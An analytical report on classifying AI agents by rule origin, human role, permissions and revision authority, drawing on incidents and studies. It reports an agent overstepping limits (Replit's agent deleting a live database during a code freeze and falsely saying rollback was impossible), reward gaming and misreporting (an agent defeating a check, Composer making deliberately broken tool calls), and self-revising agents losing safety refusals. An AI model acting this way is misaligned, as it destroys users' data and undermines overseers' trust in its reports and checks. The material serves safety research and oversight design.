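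### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from users' descriptions, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work".

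The agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is accurate, so the statement is weak evidence of what caused the action.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the directive made Lemkin at least an approver. But the agent was able to delete the database without his approval, so he was an approver only as long as the model followed the directive. Classifying the system by the user's intended role would have been reassuring, but checking what the software allowed the agent to do without him would have revealed the danger.

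Classifying the agent by rule origin gives a more useful warning here, as long as the directive is not mistaken for a written rule. If programmers had written code that refused every change during a freeze, the freeze would have held. A sentence in a prompt is an input to a learned rule, and the model may or may not act on it. The appropriate test is to give the agent such instructions in many varied sessions and count the violations. By the rule of thumb used for Tesla's tests, even 300 sessions without a violation would leave a possible violation rate of about 1%, which is high for an agent that can destroy a company's data. Nothing indicates that the agent was following a plan saved from earlier work, so a log of changes to its rules would probably not have helped.

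Replit's main remedy was to limit what the agent could access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating the development database from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. An agent that ignores a freeze can still damage that copy, but it can't directly damage customers' data.

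### Whether permissions explain more

The Replit case suggests an alternative to both classifications: ranking agents by what they have permission to do. Foster draws the underlying distinction between ability and authority with almost the same example, in which being able to delete a database does not give an agent the authority to do so for every goal.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil applies this idea. The company rates what an agent can do, then decides separately how much to let it do, based on the possible damage, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable. At the middle of five levels, an agent may carry out a multi-step job if a person approves its actions, the actions are reversible, or there are other ways to limit the harm. Changes to source code can qualify because engineers can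 restore the old version, but commands to a chemical plant can't be reversed this way. The five levels still depend heavily on the human's role, from "hands on" to "mind off", so they do not measure permissions alone.

Permissions can be hard to establish even with the source code available. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight got the highest score for the actions they could take, generally because they could run arbitrary code, and seven had the least restricted access to their surroundings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement among the three raters was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on what actions an application could take, partly because developers can add their own tools.

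A simple formula shows how permissions relate to the two classifications:

expected damage = chance of a harmful action × chance that nothing stops it × damage that the permissions allow

Knowing where an agent's decision rules come from mainly helps people estimate and reduce the chance of a harmful action, and the human's role affects the chance that someone stops it. At Replit, separating the databases greatly reduced the damage an agent could do, so both of those chances mattered much less. This protection did not require anyone to predict why an agent might delete a database. In that case, the agent's permissions were a better guide to what to fix first than the origin of its rules or the human's role.

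An agent's permissions are a poor guide to what it will do. Many agents with access to live data never delete it, and the Replit agent's permissions gave no reason to expect its false statement about the rollback. That statement could have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it and stopped trying to recover the data.

Agents also often need broad permissions to do their work. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both actions. An engineer may need an agent that can publish code or assign roles, so removing those permissions would also have prevented useful work. The problem in each case was a step the model had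 invented for one task, and the classifier caught it by comparing the step with the request.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A reviewer classifying the model by human position would have flagged any evaluation that ran without a person approving each step, which is how most automated evaluations run. A reviewer classifying it by rule origin would have recommended more testing, since testing is the main check on a learned rule, but some of these actions happened during tests. A reviewer looking at permissions would have first asked whether a model under test needed access to real websites.

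## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and code

If an agent discards its plan after one task, a mistake in that plan cannot affect the next task, but many newer agents keep some of what they produce. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines a self-evolving agent as one whose own experience updates something it stores and reuses, changing how it later behaves. These agents are the clearest candidates for the class of self-generated rules, where the expected failure is drift from the version that people tested.

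An agent can change its later behaviour in five main ways:

| What changes | Example | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | After a good rating, a customer-service agent saves a note that refunds please customers | Read the note |
| Tools | The agent writes a script for unpacking archives and reuses it in later jobs | Read and scan the script |
| Workflow | It starts drafting three answers and choosing one | Read the steps and test the result |
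| Its own code | It rewrites the program it uses to edit files | Compare the old and new code, then test |
| Model weights | Further training adjusts the numbers in its neural network | Test it, since nobody can read the numbers |

Only the last of these changes the language model itself.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from authority to act on it. For example, an assistant may have good reason to save a supplier's email. If it later treats a sentence in that email as an instruction, it is following text that nobody authorized it to follow. Similarly, a true and harmless lesson can become unsafe when the agent applies it in a situation where it does not hold.

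### Safety before and after self-revision

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They studied changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows, and called the harmful cases misevolution. For every route except tools, they compared the agent before and after it revised itself:

| What changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After |
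|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter coding model | Refused to write malicious software | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused to write malicious software | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, running on Qwen2.5-72B | Refused to write malicious software | 36.3% | 5.6% |

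Absolute-Zero generates coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The researchers looked through one model's problems and solutions and found nothing harmful, but all four Absolute-Zero models they tested became less safe, losing between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points on a general safety test.

Before its extra training, SEAgent refused to put a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare viewers on social media. After the training, it did so. Part of the rise in its unsafe actions may reflect greater skill, since an agent needs some skill to complete a harmful task. The same training raised its success rate on ordinary tasks in presentation software from 4.3% to 22.7%. But SEAgent also showed unsafe intentions more often in most categories, which greater skill explains less well.

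SE-Agent's weights stayed the same, but it worked through 50 software problems three times and saved strategies that had helped, which raised its success rate on such problems from 46% to 60%. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious software requests fell by 45 percentage points. The rate of successful attacks rose by only 20 points, so much of the code it now agreed to write was probably not working malware.

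AFlow searched for a better sequence of steps and arrived at one that generates three answers and selects one. The selection step could favour the more detailed answer, and in one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message claiming to do so. A reviewer would probably have approved the new steps, since nothing in them concerns safety. Reading a change is therefore a weak check when the change looks harmless, and rerunning the safety tests would have been more informative.

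In a second memory experiment, seven models each handled 40 requests in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The prompt included six past interactions and how well each had gone. No model gave an unsafe response without these memories, but with them the number of unsafe responses in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, a model might give a refund to a customer who asks about the exchange policy, because refunds had earned high ratings in the past. The researchers wrote the memories, so the experiment shows how models respond to a biased record but not how often agents build one.

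In another test, an agent built its own record over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its safety then collapsed. Absolute-Zero's safety, by contrast, declined gradually over 200 training steps. Regular testing can catch a gradual decline, but a single bad lesson can do damage before the next test, so someone would have to check each lesson before the agent uses it.

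None of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tried fully restored an agent's earlier safety. Extra safety training recovered about 70% of the safety that one Absolute-Zero model had lost. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss without reducing its coding score. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step also recovered about a quarter of its loss.

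For deployed agents, Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, running safety tests before it takes effect, and keeping earlier versions to revert to. The rule-origin hypothesis proposes similar checks for self-generated rules. The study reports no experiments with these measures, so it is stronger evidence for the failure the hypothesis predicts than for the remedy.

### Drift, or a fault that was there from the start

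The experiments on tools had no earlier version to compare with. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool in the first task of each pair and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was at fault in 34.5% of tasks, and in the other 31% the agent used a secure tool carelessly. An agent that wrote every script afresh might have made many of the same mistakes, so these figures are better evidence about the starting models than about drift.

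Another of their experiments did compare agents with and without memories of earlier work. The researchers gave agents 30 tasks that needed tools, but made sure none of the tools worked. Qwen3-Coder invented a result in 19 of the tasks without the memories and in 22 with them, so most of the problem was there from the start.

To measure drift, researchers need to give the same tests to two copies of an agent, one that revises itself and one that does not. They also need to keep the rest of the setup constant, because prompts affect safety too. Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of requests for malicious software at the start of the workflow experiment, but 46.3% of the same requests at the start of a memory experiment.

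Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that memories collected only from harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, and that the cause was the content of the memories rather than the length they added to the prompt. In a web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without memories and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with ordinary instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%. The other four models in this test showed the same pattern.

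The researchers then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to do a task, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside, without covering when to refuse. But some had only corrected the format of the agent's output. These corrections explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a household test. In those cases, the starting agent had seemed safe because a formatting error stopped it from finishing the task, and the memory exposed a fault the agent already had.

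Saving examples of refusals as well made the agents safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. A rule that keeps only useful memories is therefore likely to make agents less safe, while adding refusals indiscriminately is likely to make them less useful.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents as personal assistants to a fictional user with 89 files of emails, appointments, health records and other data. One agent in each pair could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary tasks. The researchers then froze that agent and gave both agents new tasks. The self-revising agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none.

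The zero is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests that only the self-revising agent would fail. The full set of candidate tests is a fairer comparison. Each kind of agent made 3,435 attempts. The self-revising agents failed 1,105 times (32%), and the others failed 833 times (24%). Both agents in a pair failed in 591 cases, only the self-revising agent failed in 514, and only the other agent failed in 242.

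More than half of the self-revising agents' failures therefore occurred on tasks where the unchanged agent failed too. Some of the remaining 514 are probably due to chance, since an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. The difference between 514 and 242, about 8% of all attempts, is a better estimate of how many failures self-revision added. Even that may be too high, because the search favoured tests on which the two agents would behave differently. Drift did occur in these experiments, but an overseer who reviewed only changes would miss most of the failures.

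In SEABench, agents that could revise their tools failed 56% of the final tests, compared with 39% for those that revised their instructions and 37% for those that revised their memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a script that the agent calls.

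### A coding agent that edits its own code

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested the changes instead.

The machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement to its own code and implements it. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

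After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace particular pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The gains carried over when the researchers swapped in a newer language model. With that model, the improved agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

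Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the program kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. With the full archive, the search could continue from older agents, and the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues kept every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour, but a coding benchmark would not reveal whether an agent had begun to refuse fewer harmful requests, as SE-Agent did. In a side experiment meant to reduce false outputs, one agent raised its score by defeating the check for them instead of producing fewer.

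The Darwin Gödel Machine is a poor example of self-generated rules in the strict sense. People set the language model, the benchmark and the procedure for choosing parent agents, and all the rewriting happened before anyone used the result. If its makers froze the best agent and released it, its code would count as learned rules, although engineers could read it. Gaming the check is also the kind of failure expected of learned rules.

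Later systems have fewer of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### A product retrained every five hours

Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, has learned from its users through frequent retraining. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results have not declined significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company could release more than 30 versions a week.

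In a comparison conducted with real users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. If uncorrected, the habit of asking questions would have sharply reduced how often it edited code.

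Composer is a border case between learned and self-generated rules. Both faults were specification gaming, and the company fixed both by correcting the reward. It noticed the excessive questions by monitoring the model in use. The check recommended for learned rules was therefore the right way to repair Composer, but the company had to keep monitoring the model because it changed repeatedly.

### Asking who may change a rule

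In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) would classify self-modifying agents by who has permission to change their rules, instead of by where the rules came from. He writes about the software that runs computers, such as databases and schedulers. He thinks people often confuse this permission, which he calls revision authority, with occupancy, his word for carrying out a decision.

One of his examples is a cache, a small, fast store for data that a program may soon need again. When the cache is full, the computer has to remove something to make room. Tan divides the decisions involved into levels, each of which limits the choices below it:

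| Level | Decision about the cache |
|---|---|
| Purpose | How fast the system must respond, such as within 2 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests |
| Design | What information the removal rule may use |
| Implementation | Which program applies the rule |
| Policy | Which of the program's available settings to use |
| Runtime | Whether to remove this item now |

A neural network could make the runtime decision thousands of times a second and still have no power to change its own weights, code or purpose. Tan calls such a network "an expensive resident" and does not consider it autonomous. By the same reasoning, ordinary code can carry out every removal in a highly autonomous system, if an AI has permission to rewrite that code. His ladder has three grades:

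| Grade | What the AI may change | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning | Settings that the program already offers | A log of what changed in the workload, how the AI adjusted the settings and what happened |
| Self-rewriting | The program, within a fixed design | The code change, proof that it passed verification, the evidence that triggered it and a retained fallback |
| Self-architecting | The design itself | The new design and new checks, with an argument that people can audit for why the essential requirements still hold |

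To see why the grades differ, suppose a program requests A, B, C and D in a repeating cycle, using a cache that holds three items. When the cache is full, it removes the least recently used item. Loading D therefore removes A, which the program requests next. Loading A then removes B, which the program requests after that, and the pattern continues, so every request misses the cache.

Suppose the only setting is a time limit, after which the cache removes any unused item. A self-tuning system can shorten the limit, which only removes items sooner, or lengthen it, which makes no difference. Adjusting its settings can achieve nothing more, a condition Tan calls saturation. A self-rewriting system can replace the rule. If the new rule always keeps A and B and alternates C and D in the third place, half the requests succeed. A self-architecting system could also let the rule use new information,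 such as which program made each request.

### Triggers, fallbacks and rewritten checkers

Something has to detect when tuning no longer works. In what Tan calls the weak form of self-rewriting, a person or a schedule starts the revision. In the strong form, the system has an escalation detector that detects this saturation and triggers the writing of new code. Tan considers detection harder than writing the code, because the detector has to determine whether a whole family of rules is still adequate. In the cache, it would have to detect that requests keep failing at every time limit and distinguish this from a brief surge in traffic.

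The new code must then pass verification, for example by replaying recorded requests and checking that the cache never returns the wrong data. The system also keeps a verified fallback that involves no AI, which here is the original rule. Suppose the program later cycles through E, F and G. Under the original rule, the cache would soon hold all three, but the new rule reserves two places for A and B, so every request fails again. Returning to the fallback limits the loss. Tan specifies that the switch must be quick and reversible, and that neither version may corrupt data the other needs.

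A fallback suits a cache because removing the wrong item usually only causes a delay. If a customer-service agent has learned to grant every refund, restoring its old memory does not recover the money. The lesson may also have spread to other notes, tools or agents before anyone noticed. Chen and colleagues found little research on removing such copies, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. For agents like this, checking a change before it takes effect is more useful than being able to reverse it.

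A self-architecting AI that changes its design may also have to change the checks on it, because engineers wrote those checks to fit the old design. A faulty redesign could then come with a test that it passes. Tan argues that people must be able to audit the new checks, which limits any redesign to what people can understand. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a stricter option, an evaluator that the system cannot modify and that can halt everything else. The system could not defeat such an evaluator from inside, but the evaluator might become outdated as the rest of the system changed.

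### Tan's reading of the driving levels

Tan compares his ladder with the SAE levels of driving automation. A learned component that runs while a person watches for trouble resembles Level 2, which he considers the most dangerous arrangement because it invites complacency. Rewriting code within limits that people set, with a verified fallback, corresponds to Level 4, where the car provides its own fallback. Self-architecting corresponds to Level 5. Even a Level 5 car would let its passengers choose the destination, and Tan thinks people should likewise keep control of a system's purpose.

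The comparison works well for who handles a failure but less well for revision, because the SAE levels do not cover who changes the software. Tan acknowledges that a car on the road usually runs a frozen rule, and says the comparison must cover the company's whole process of collecting data, preparing updates, testing them and sending them to the fleet. He places this process in the self-rewriting grade. By his own definitions, however, retraining a driving network only changes its weights, which is self-tuning, and code that human engineers rewrite does not count towards the AI's authority.

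### Whether anyone keeps authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) also defines autonomy by authority, but means authority over the agent instead of over its rules. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate, an authorisation that specifies what the agent may do on their behalf and that they can withdraw. Otherwise it is autonomous, even if people originally gave it all its goals.

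A coding agent working for a developer is delegated because it acts for the developer. A program that plays games against itself can be autonomous, even though people chose the game. An agent's owner may not be the person it acts for. For example, if a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act, and the vendor can shut it down. An autonomous agent acts for no one but still has an owner, who is responsible for it.

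This distinction helps establish who must answer for an agent's behaviour, which neither rule origin nor Tan's ladder does. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. The simulated customer-service agent still acted for a business after learning to give unreasonable refunds. A business in that position could withdraw the agent's mandate, but only after noticing the change.

### How far revision authority can replace rule origin

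Tan's question is a clear improvement within the third class. The label "self-generated" groups a warehouse robot that adjusts one distance with an agent that can rewrite its own tests, whereas classifying them by revision authority separates them. It also lets an owner decide what an agent may change, and what evidence it must leave, before any new rule exists. People can trace a rule's origin only once the rule exists.

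These grades are a poor measure of danger, though. Tan admits that the line between code and settings is a matter of convention, and he counts a network's weights as settings. Retraining every weight in Composer would therefore be self-tuning, the same grade as adjusting a time limit. Saved notes would usually fall in that grade too, yet SE-Agent's notes cut its refusals almost in half. An overseer needs to record what an agent may change and also test how much those changes can affect its behaviour.

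Revision authority also cannot replace the distinction between written and learned rules. Tan gives no grade to a database index that cannot revise itself, whether engineers tuned it by hand or a company trained and froze it. For the same reason, the Patriot's classification criteria and Epic's original sepsis program would both have no grade, although the criteria needed a careful reading and the program needed local trials.

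## A profile that includes rule origin among eight dimensions

A regulator can record both where a system's decision rules came from and what part people play while it operates. INSYTE, the framework by Porter and colleagues, rates a system on these two characteristics and six others, giving it a profile instead of a single class.

### Eight ratings for one system

INSYTE rates each characteristic from 0 to 5. Two of them describe the system's design. Underspecification is its ability to do its job without explicit instructions, and adaptiveness is its ability to cope with uncertainty and change. Breadth and depth describe how varied and how complex its tasks are, while diversity and dynamism describe how varied and how changeable its surroundings are. The last two are independence from intervention and independence from oversight. They get separate ratings because a system may rarely need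 help and still need frequent monitoring, for example because the law requires it. An online tool plots the eight ratings as a shape on a chart, and there are

6⁸ = 1,679,616

possible profiles.

Underspecification is the closest of the eight to rule origin, and adaptiveness partly covers whether a system changes during use:

| Level | Underspecification | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People encoded all the requirements as rules | Works only where nothing is uncertain and nothing changes |
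| 1 | People encoded most of them, typically over two-thirds, and the system learned the rest | Reacts to one type of change with a few predefined tactics |
| 2 | People encoded a smaller part, typically under one-third, and the system learned the rest | Reacts to several known types of change with predefined tactics |
| 3 | The system learned most of them from labelled data, or by trial and error with a fully specified environment or frequent human feedback | Handles a few foreseen types, partly with tactics it works out itself |
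| 4 | It learned them from mostly unlabelled data, or by trial and error with a partly specified environment or infrequent feedback | Acts in advance on several foreseen types, often with tactics it works out itself |
| 5 | People mostly gave it high-level objectives | Also copes with unforeseen types, and learns to do so better over time |

Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of freedom that single scales tend to merge. A system gains the first before use, when engineers leave more of its behaviour to training, and the second during use, when an operator stops intervening. Two of the three driving components in their example show that a system can have more of one kind and less of the other. An emergency brake whose decisions follow mostly written rules scores 1 for underspecification and 3 for independence from intervention. Software that negotiates road junctions scores 3 for underspecification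 but only 1 for independence from intervention, because it still needs frequent help. A scale of human position would place the junction software below the brake, although people wrote less of it and a reviewer could learn less by reading it.

### Two assistants that phone patients

Another example nearly provides the comparison needed to test rule origin. CLARA is an assistant that phones patients, for instance to check for complications after routine surgery. Its first version follows a script and uses trained classifiers only to sort patients' answers into predefined categories. The second is a large language model that conducts the conversation from a prompt. In both versions, a clinician chooses whom the system calls and follows up the patients it flags, but does not intervene during the call.

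| Version | Underspecification | Adaptiveness | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA 1, scripted | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| CLARA 2, language model | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The design ratings suggest that a hospital should check the two versions differently, which it would have no reason to do if it looked only at the clinician's role. A surgeon could read the first version's script and notice a missing symptom. The second version has no script, so the hospital would need to test it on many simulated patients, including vague and talkative ones. Porter and colleagues do not report failures of either version, so the argument for different checks rests on reasoning alone.

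The CLARA ratings also expose a problem with the scale. CLARA 2 is rated 2 for underspecification, although its makers say that most of its conversation came from unlabelled data, which matches level 4. CLARA 3 is rated higher, at 3, even though it places language models within a framework of written rules. Levels 0 to 2 measure how much of the rules people wrote, while levels 3 to 5 mostly measure how the system learned, so a language model with a few added rules fits both halves of the scale. A system with half its requirements written and half learned fits neither level 1 nor level 2.

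The adaptiveness scale has a different weakness. It does not distinguish systems that adjust their responses from systems that update themselves. CLARA 2 gets 4 because it can, for example, chat to build rapport and then steer the patient back to symptoms, which a frozen model with a fixed prompt could do. SCANNER 2, a robot that inspects solar farms, also gets 4, but it can update its trained models after each mission. Only a system that updates itself in this way can drift from the version that people tested.

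One evaluator found adaptiveness hard to rate because it becomes visible only after a system has operated under uncertainty. Porter and colleagues reply that people should rate the system as its makers intend it to operate. The profile can then serve as a benchmark for later behaviour, but at release it will not show a change that nobody intended.

### What the evaluation measured

Sixteen researchers and practitioners evaluated INSYTE, seven in a first round and nine in a second. Half worked in healthcare, and half had at least ten years' experience. Each applied the framework to an AI system and then answered a questionnaire. In the first round, four of the seven said the process was easy, quite easy or took some effort, rather than difficult. After the team clarified the level descriptions and added examples, all nine people in the second round did so. Fifteen of the sixteen thought INSYTE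 could be useful in their work, mainly for helping engineers, users and regulators understand one another.

These results concern usability and expected usefulness. Porter and colleagues did not compare profiles with later accidents, and they do not report whether two people rating the same system arrive at the same profile. Their own examples give some reason to doubt that raters would agree, because SCANNER 2 and SCANNER 3 have word-for-word identical descriptions of how they got their rules, but one gets 2 for underspecification and the other gets 3.

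The paper makes a testable prediction that a system in a high-risk field is less likely to cause unforeseen harm if it has low ratings for characteristics such as underspecification. Australia's Robodebt formula would have been rated 0, yet it led to unlawful claims on a huge scale. Lawyers had foreseen the problem, so the case does not refute the prediction, but it is a reason not to relax oversight just because a rating is low.

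A profile could be more useful for finding dangerous combinations. One evaluator cited a rigidly specified system in a very dynamic environment. The Patriot batteries of 2003 come close to this example, because they applied written criteria in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Their underspecification rating alone would have looked reassuring.

### The OECD's questions

The OECD (2022) framework for classifying AI systems separates how a model gets its rules from whether those rules change later. A model's knowledge can come from human-written rules, from data through one of several kinds of learning, or from both. Once in the field, the model may not evolve at all, may learn from the results of its own actions, as a robot arm does when it practises picking up a cup, or may adapt to a stream of data that it cannot influence, such as stock prices. The framework also distinguishes four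 levels of autonomy, from systems that only make recommendations to those that act without human involvement.

The OECD's question about evolution is better for predicting drift than INSYTE's adaptiveness scale, because a frozen system that handles surprises well should still get the answer "no evolution". The OECD asks it because models that evolve may change their behaviour in unforeseen ways, but it does not ask who must approve a change.

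Deciding whether a system evolves during operation requires a clear boundary between its rule and its input. The OECD's worked example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, classifies it as evolving during operation, although ordinary use does not change its weights. The reason may be that GPT-3 can learn from examples in its prompt, which the OECD also notes. But if those examples disappear when the task ends, they are better treated as input than as part of the rule.

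In June 2021 the OECD asked the public to try a draft of the framework, and 151 people completed a classification of one of seven example systems. On how the model was built, an average of 56% agreed on an answer, and 27% of responses were uncertain or blank. Agreement on the system's level of autonomy was also 56%, but only 10% of responses were uncertain or blank. Rule origin was therefore about as hard to rate consistently as human position. The OECD gives no agreement figure for whether a model evolves in use, which matters most for self-generated rules.

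### Can people agree on a rating?

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes a larger experiment at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aiken tested four frameworks on 361 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read short descriptions of real systems and made 1,831 classifications. Three frameworks covered only autonomy and impact. The fourth, an early version of the OECD's framework, had nine dimensions.

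Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level experts chose. The best of the three short frameworks replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", which describe what the system does without a person. Only 44% of its ratings were both consistent and accurate. People using it rated impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy consistently for two.

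Aiken gave a rubric, a table summarising the levels, to only some of the people using the first framework. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of their ratings, significantly less often than those who had it. Adding a rubric would be an easy improvement for any regulator who asks companies to classify their own systems.

Impact was easier to rate partly because people can often infer it from a system's purpose. For example, a mistake by a missile-defence system could clearly kill people. To rate autonomy, people also have to know what happens between the system's output and the final action, and a short description may leave that out. People agreed most often about systems with the highest level of autonomy. They had more trouble with those in the middle, where a regulator most needs to know whether a person can stop a mistake.

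For two systems, one that spots people in the water and one that scores the quality of face images, a random pair of respondents using the first framework with its rubric agreed on autonomy only 28% of the time. That framework had four levels of autonomy. If everyone had guessed at random, a pair would have agreed

4 × (1/4)² = 25%

of the time. Expertise may not solve the problem. A separate group of 11 US government staff gave consistent ratings for 57% of impact questions but only 29% of autonomy questions, although so small a group proves little.

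The nine-dimension framework also included rule origin, meaning whether a system acquired its capabilities from expert knowledge, from data, or from data and its own experience. People rated only one of seven systems consistently and accurately on this dimension. The description of that system, AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, mentioned that it had learned by playing against itself. The description of Aegis, a missile-defence system, did not indicate where its rules came from. For most systems, between 50% and 60% of people chose the right answer. In the same framework, people did not rate any system consistently and accurately for autonomy.

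The experiment suggests that assessors should use design documents to determine rule origin. A maker knows whether it programmed or trained a system, while someone reading a public description often has to guess. The experiment does not support preferring human position on the grounds that it is easier to observe.

### The missing test

To find out whether rule origin predicts failures, researchers would need records of many accidents, each listing the system's rule origin, the human's position and what went wrong. The most obvious source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

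Its basic record has no field for the technology or the cause, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out. Researchers have added labels to some incidents, and three of their fields come close to what the test needs:

| What the test needs | Closest field | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Human position | Autonomy: in the loop, on the loop or fully autonomous | Labels cover only some incidents |
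| Rule origin | AI technology, such as a transformer neural network | The name of a technology does not show whether the rules changed in use |
| Kind of failure | Technical failure, such as too little training data | Experts often have to infer it |

The autonomy field belongs to a set of labels that CSET applied to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued. The other two fields belong to a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures, which covered 188 incidents according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). At most 188 incidents could therefore have had all three labels at that point. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports 279 additions since the start of 2025, after CSET had stopped applying the autonomy labels.

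The database also uses labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, including one for whether a risk arises before or after deployment. This label resembles the timing part of rule origin, but it records when the risk arises rather than when the system's decision rules were formed. Risks from a frozen network that meets unfamiliar conditions and from an agent that rewrites its own memory could both be labeled "after deployment".

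No published analysis appears to link autonomy, technology and technical failure across these incidents. CSET came closest. Aiken reported in 2021 that annotators had used news articles to classify more than 100 systems involved in incidents, using the nine-dimension framework that covered both rule origin and autonomy. The analysis, which she described as preliminary, was meant to see whether people could extract such information from news articles. No comparison with the kinds of failure seems to have followed.

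Running that comparison on the existing labels would risk circular reasoning. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so experts infer likely causes from public information. An expert who knows that a system used a neural network may suspect distribution shift because networks often fail that way. The labels would then show a link between learned rules and distribution shift even if the real cause was a programming error. To avoid this, whoever classifies the failures should not know the system's rule origin.

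### Who is missing from the record

The database lacks a denominator, the number of systems in use or how much people use them. Suppose it contained 80 incidents involving learned rules and 20 involving written rules. Learned rules would look four times as dangerous. If 8 million systems with learned rules and 1 million with written rules were in use, the rates would be

80 / 8 million = 10 per million

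20 / 1 million = 20 per million

and written rules would be twice as likely to cause an incident. These numbers are invented, but nobody can calculate the real rates from a list of incidents.

The hypothesis about rule origin is mainly about which kind of failure occurs, so a researcher could avoid this problem by comparing the mix of failures within each class. But reporting bias can distort the mix too. Suppose that learned systems exploit their objective exactly as often as they fail in new conditions, and that journalists report the second kind three times as often, because a car crash makes better news than a model cheating on a coding task. Failures in new conditions would then make up

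3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

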